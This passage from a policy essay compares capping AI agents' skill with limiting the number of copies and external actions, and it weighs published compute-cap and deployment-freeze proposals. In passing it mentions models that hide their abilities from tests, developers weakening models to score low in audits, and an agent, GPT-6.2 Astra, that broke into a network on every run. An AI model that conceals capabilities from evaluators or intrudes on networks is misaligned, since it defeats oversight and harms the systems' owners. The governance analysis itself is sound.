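The uncertainty still matters, especially in the stricter version, where the highest figure is more than 12 times the lowest. But it no longer decides whether the model is legal. If the test is wrong, a principal is allowed somewhat too many or too few copies, which is a much less serious error than misjudging whether the model is legal at all.

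The formula suits harms that depend on skill, such as break-ins and the sharing of discoveries. It would be wrong for ordinary mistakes, which a more skilled model makes less often. So a regulator should tie the cap on copies to skill, but set the cap on external actions without regard to skill.

Developers would want low scores under this rule, since a lower score lets their customers run more copies. They might give auditors a version with poor tools or a small thinking budget. The auditor should therefore choose the tools and the budget. Untested models should get the same limit as the most skilled ones, because otherwise developers would avoid the test.

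Others have proposed duties that grow with skill. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes requiring AI companies to spend a quarter of their computing power on safety once a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, and more as scores rise further. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, which is 36 points short. A doubling of the time horizon used to correspond to about five points, so the gap is about seven doublings, or roughly two years at the current pace. Like the ceiling, this duty relies on a score, but it gives companies time to prepare.

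The closest published comparison of the two kinds of rule is *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a post on the forum LessWrong by elifland and romeo (2026) about AI research inside AI companies. They compare a cap on the share of computing power used to make AI more capable with delays or freezes on the models that may do such research. A freeze forbids companies to use any model above a set level of skill for this work, so it is a ceiling on skill for one purpose. Their tentative view is that the cap is about as good or slightly better, and that using both would be ideal because the cap slows progress at once while the freeze has longer-term benefits.

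### A stopgap while auditors build better tests

A volume limit could also be a temporary measure that better rules later replace, as Larsen and Dean (2026) argue for the research cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They estimate that limiting such research to 15 percent of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI itself) by about a year. They consider this insufficient by itself and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

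Their plan could, as a side effect, increase the number of agents running. In their example, a company reduces capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power, and the share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, so the company could run almost three times as many copies for its customers. Because a cap on one use of computing power can increase another, this plan wouldn't replace a limit on agents' external actions.

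Compliance with the cap is also difficult to measure. In the fuller version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) say that the basic auditing method wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If this means 6 percent of the company's total computing power, a company that reports 15 percent could be using 21 percent.

The shrinking-limit formula gives a rough estimate of the delay from a cap on agents. If output per copy grows as fast as the time horizon, cutting the number of copies to a tenth offsets 3.6 × log₂(10) ≈ 12 months of growth, and cutting it to a hundredth offsets two years. If output per copy grows more slowly, as it probably does, the delay is longer.

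A stopgap limit can easily become permanent, because large companies adapt to it and may come to like being protected from smaller rivals. It can also make building better tests seem less urgent. A law could guard against both problems by giving the limit an end date and funding the tests from the start.

### If a government could choose only one rule

Supporters of a ceiling can point to the network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into on every run, since a limit of one copy would not have prevented this. If a single agent can cause a catastrophe, the only reliable protection is to let no one run such an agent. A ceiling also works without knowing who the user is, because using false identities to run more copies of a sub-expert agent doesn't make the agent more skilled.

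The best reply is that this argument describes a perfect ceiling. A real one relies on a test with wide margins of error, and users can add tools and computation after the audit. A ceiling also doesn't stop a fraudster from running a million certified agents. But imperfect tests are still useful when differences in skill are large, as they were between GPT-6.2 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got into that network.

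Supporters of a volume limit can argue that it works without anyone understanding what a model can do. The limit applies even to models that nobody has tested, that hid their abilities or that somebody recently improved. A receiving service can enforce it by counting, and the regulator can quickly correct a limit that is too high or too low.

However, a low limit gives little protection if each action can do great damage, and agents are quickly becoming more skilled. To hold back a very capable agent, the limit would have to be so low that it also stopped most honest work. This objection is decisive for the most serious attacks but weak for spam and fraud.

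| Test | Ceiling on skill | Volume limit |
|---|---|---|
| Can a regulator measure it? | Only roughly; the result depends on the tasks, tools and thinking budget | Yes for external actions, less well for copies; tracing them to one person is hard |
| How long does the number stay valid? | Months; new tools and extra computation raise skill after the test | Years for external actions; a cap on copies may have to shrink, by up to tenfold a year |
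| What does a mistake cost? | A whole product lost, or permission for every copy of a dangerous model | Usually a proportional and reversible amount of harm or delay |
| How soon could it start? | Soon for software tasks, later for other work | Within months at large services, longer where identity checks are missing |
| Which harms does it miss? | Spam, fraud and other harm from many ordinary acts; agents that outpace people | Harm from one highly skilled act; private preparation, if it covers only external actions |
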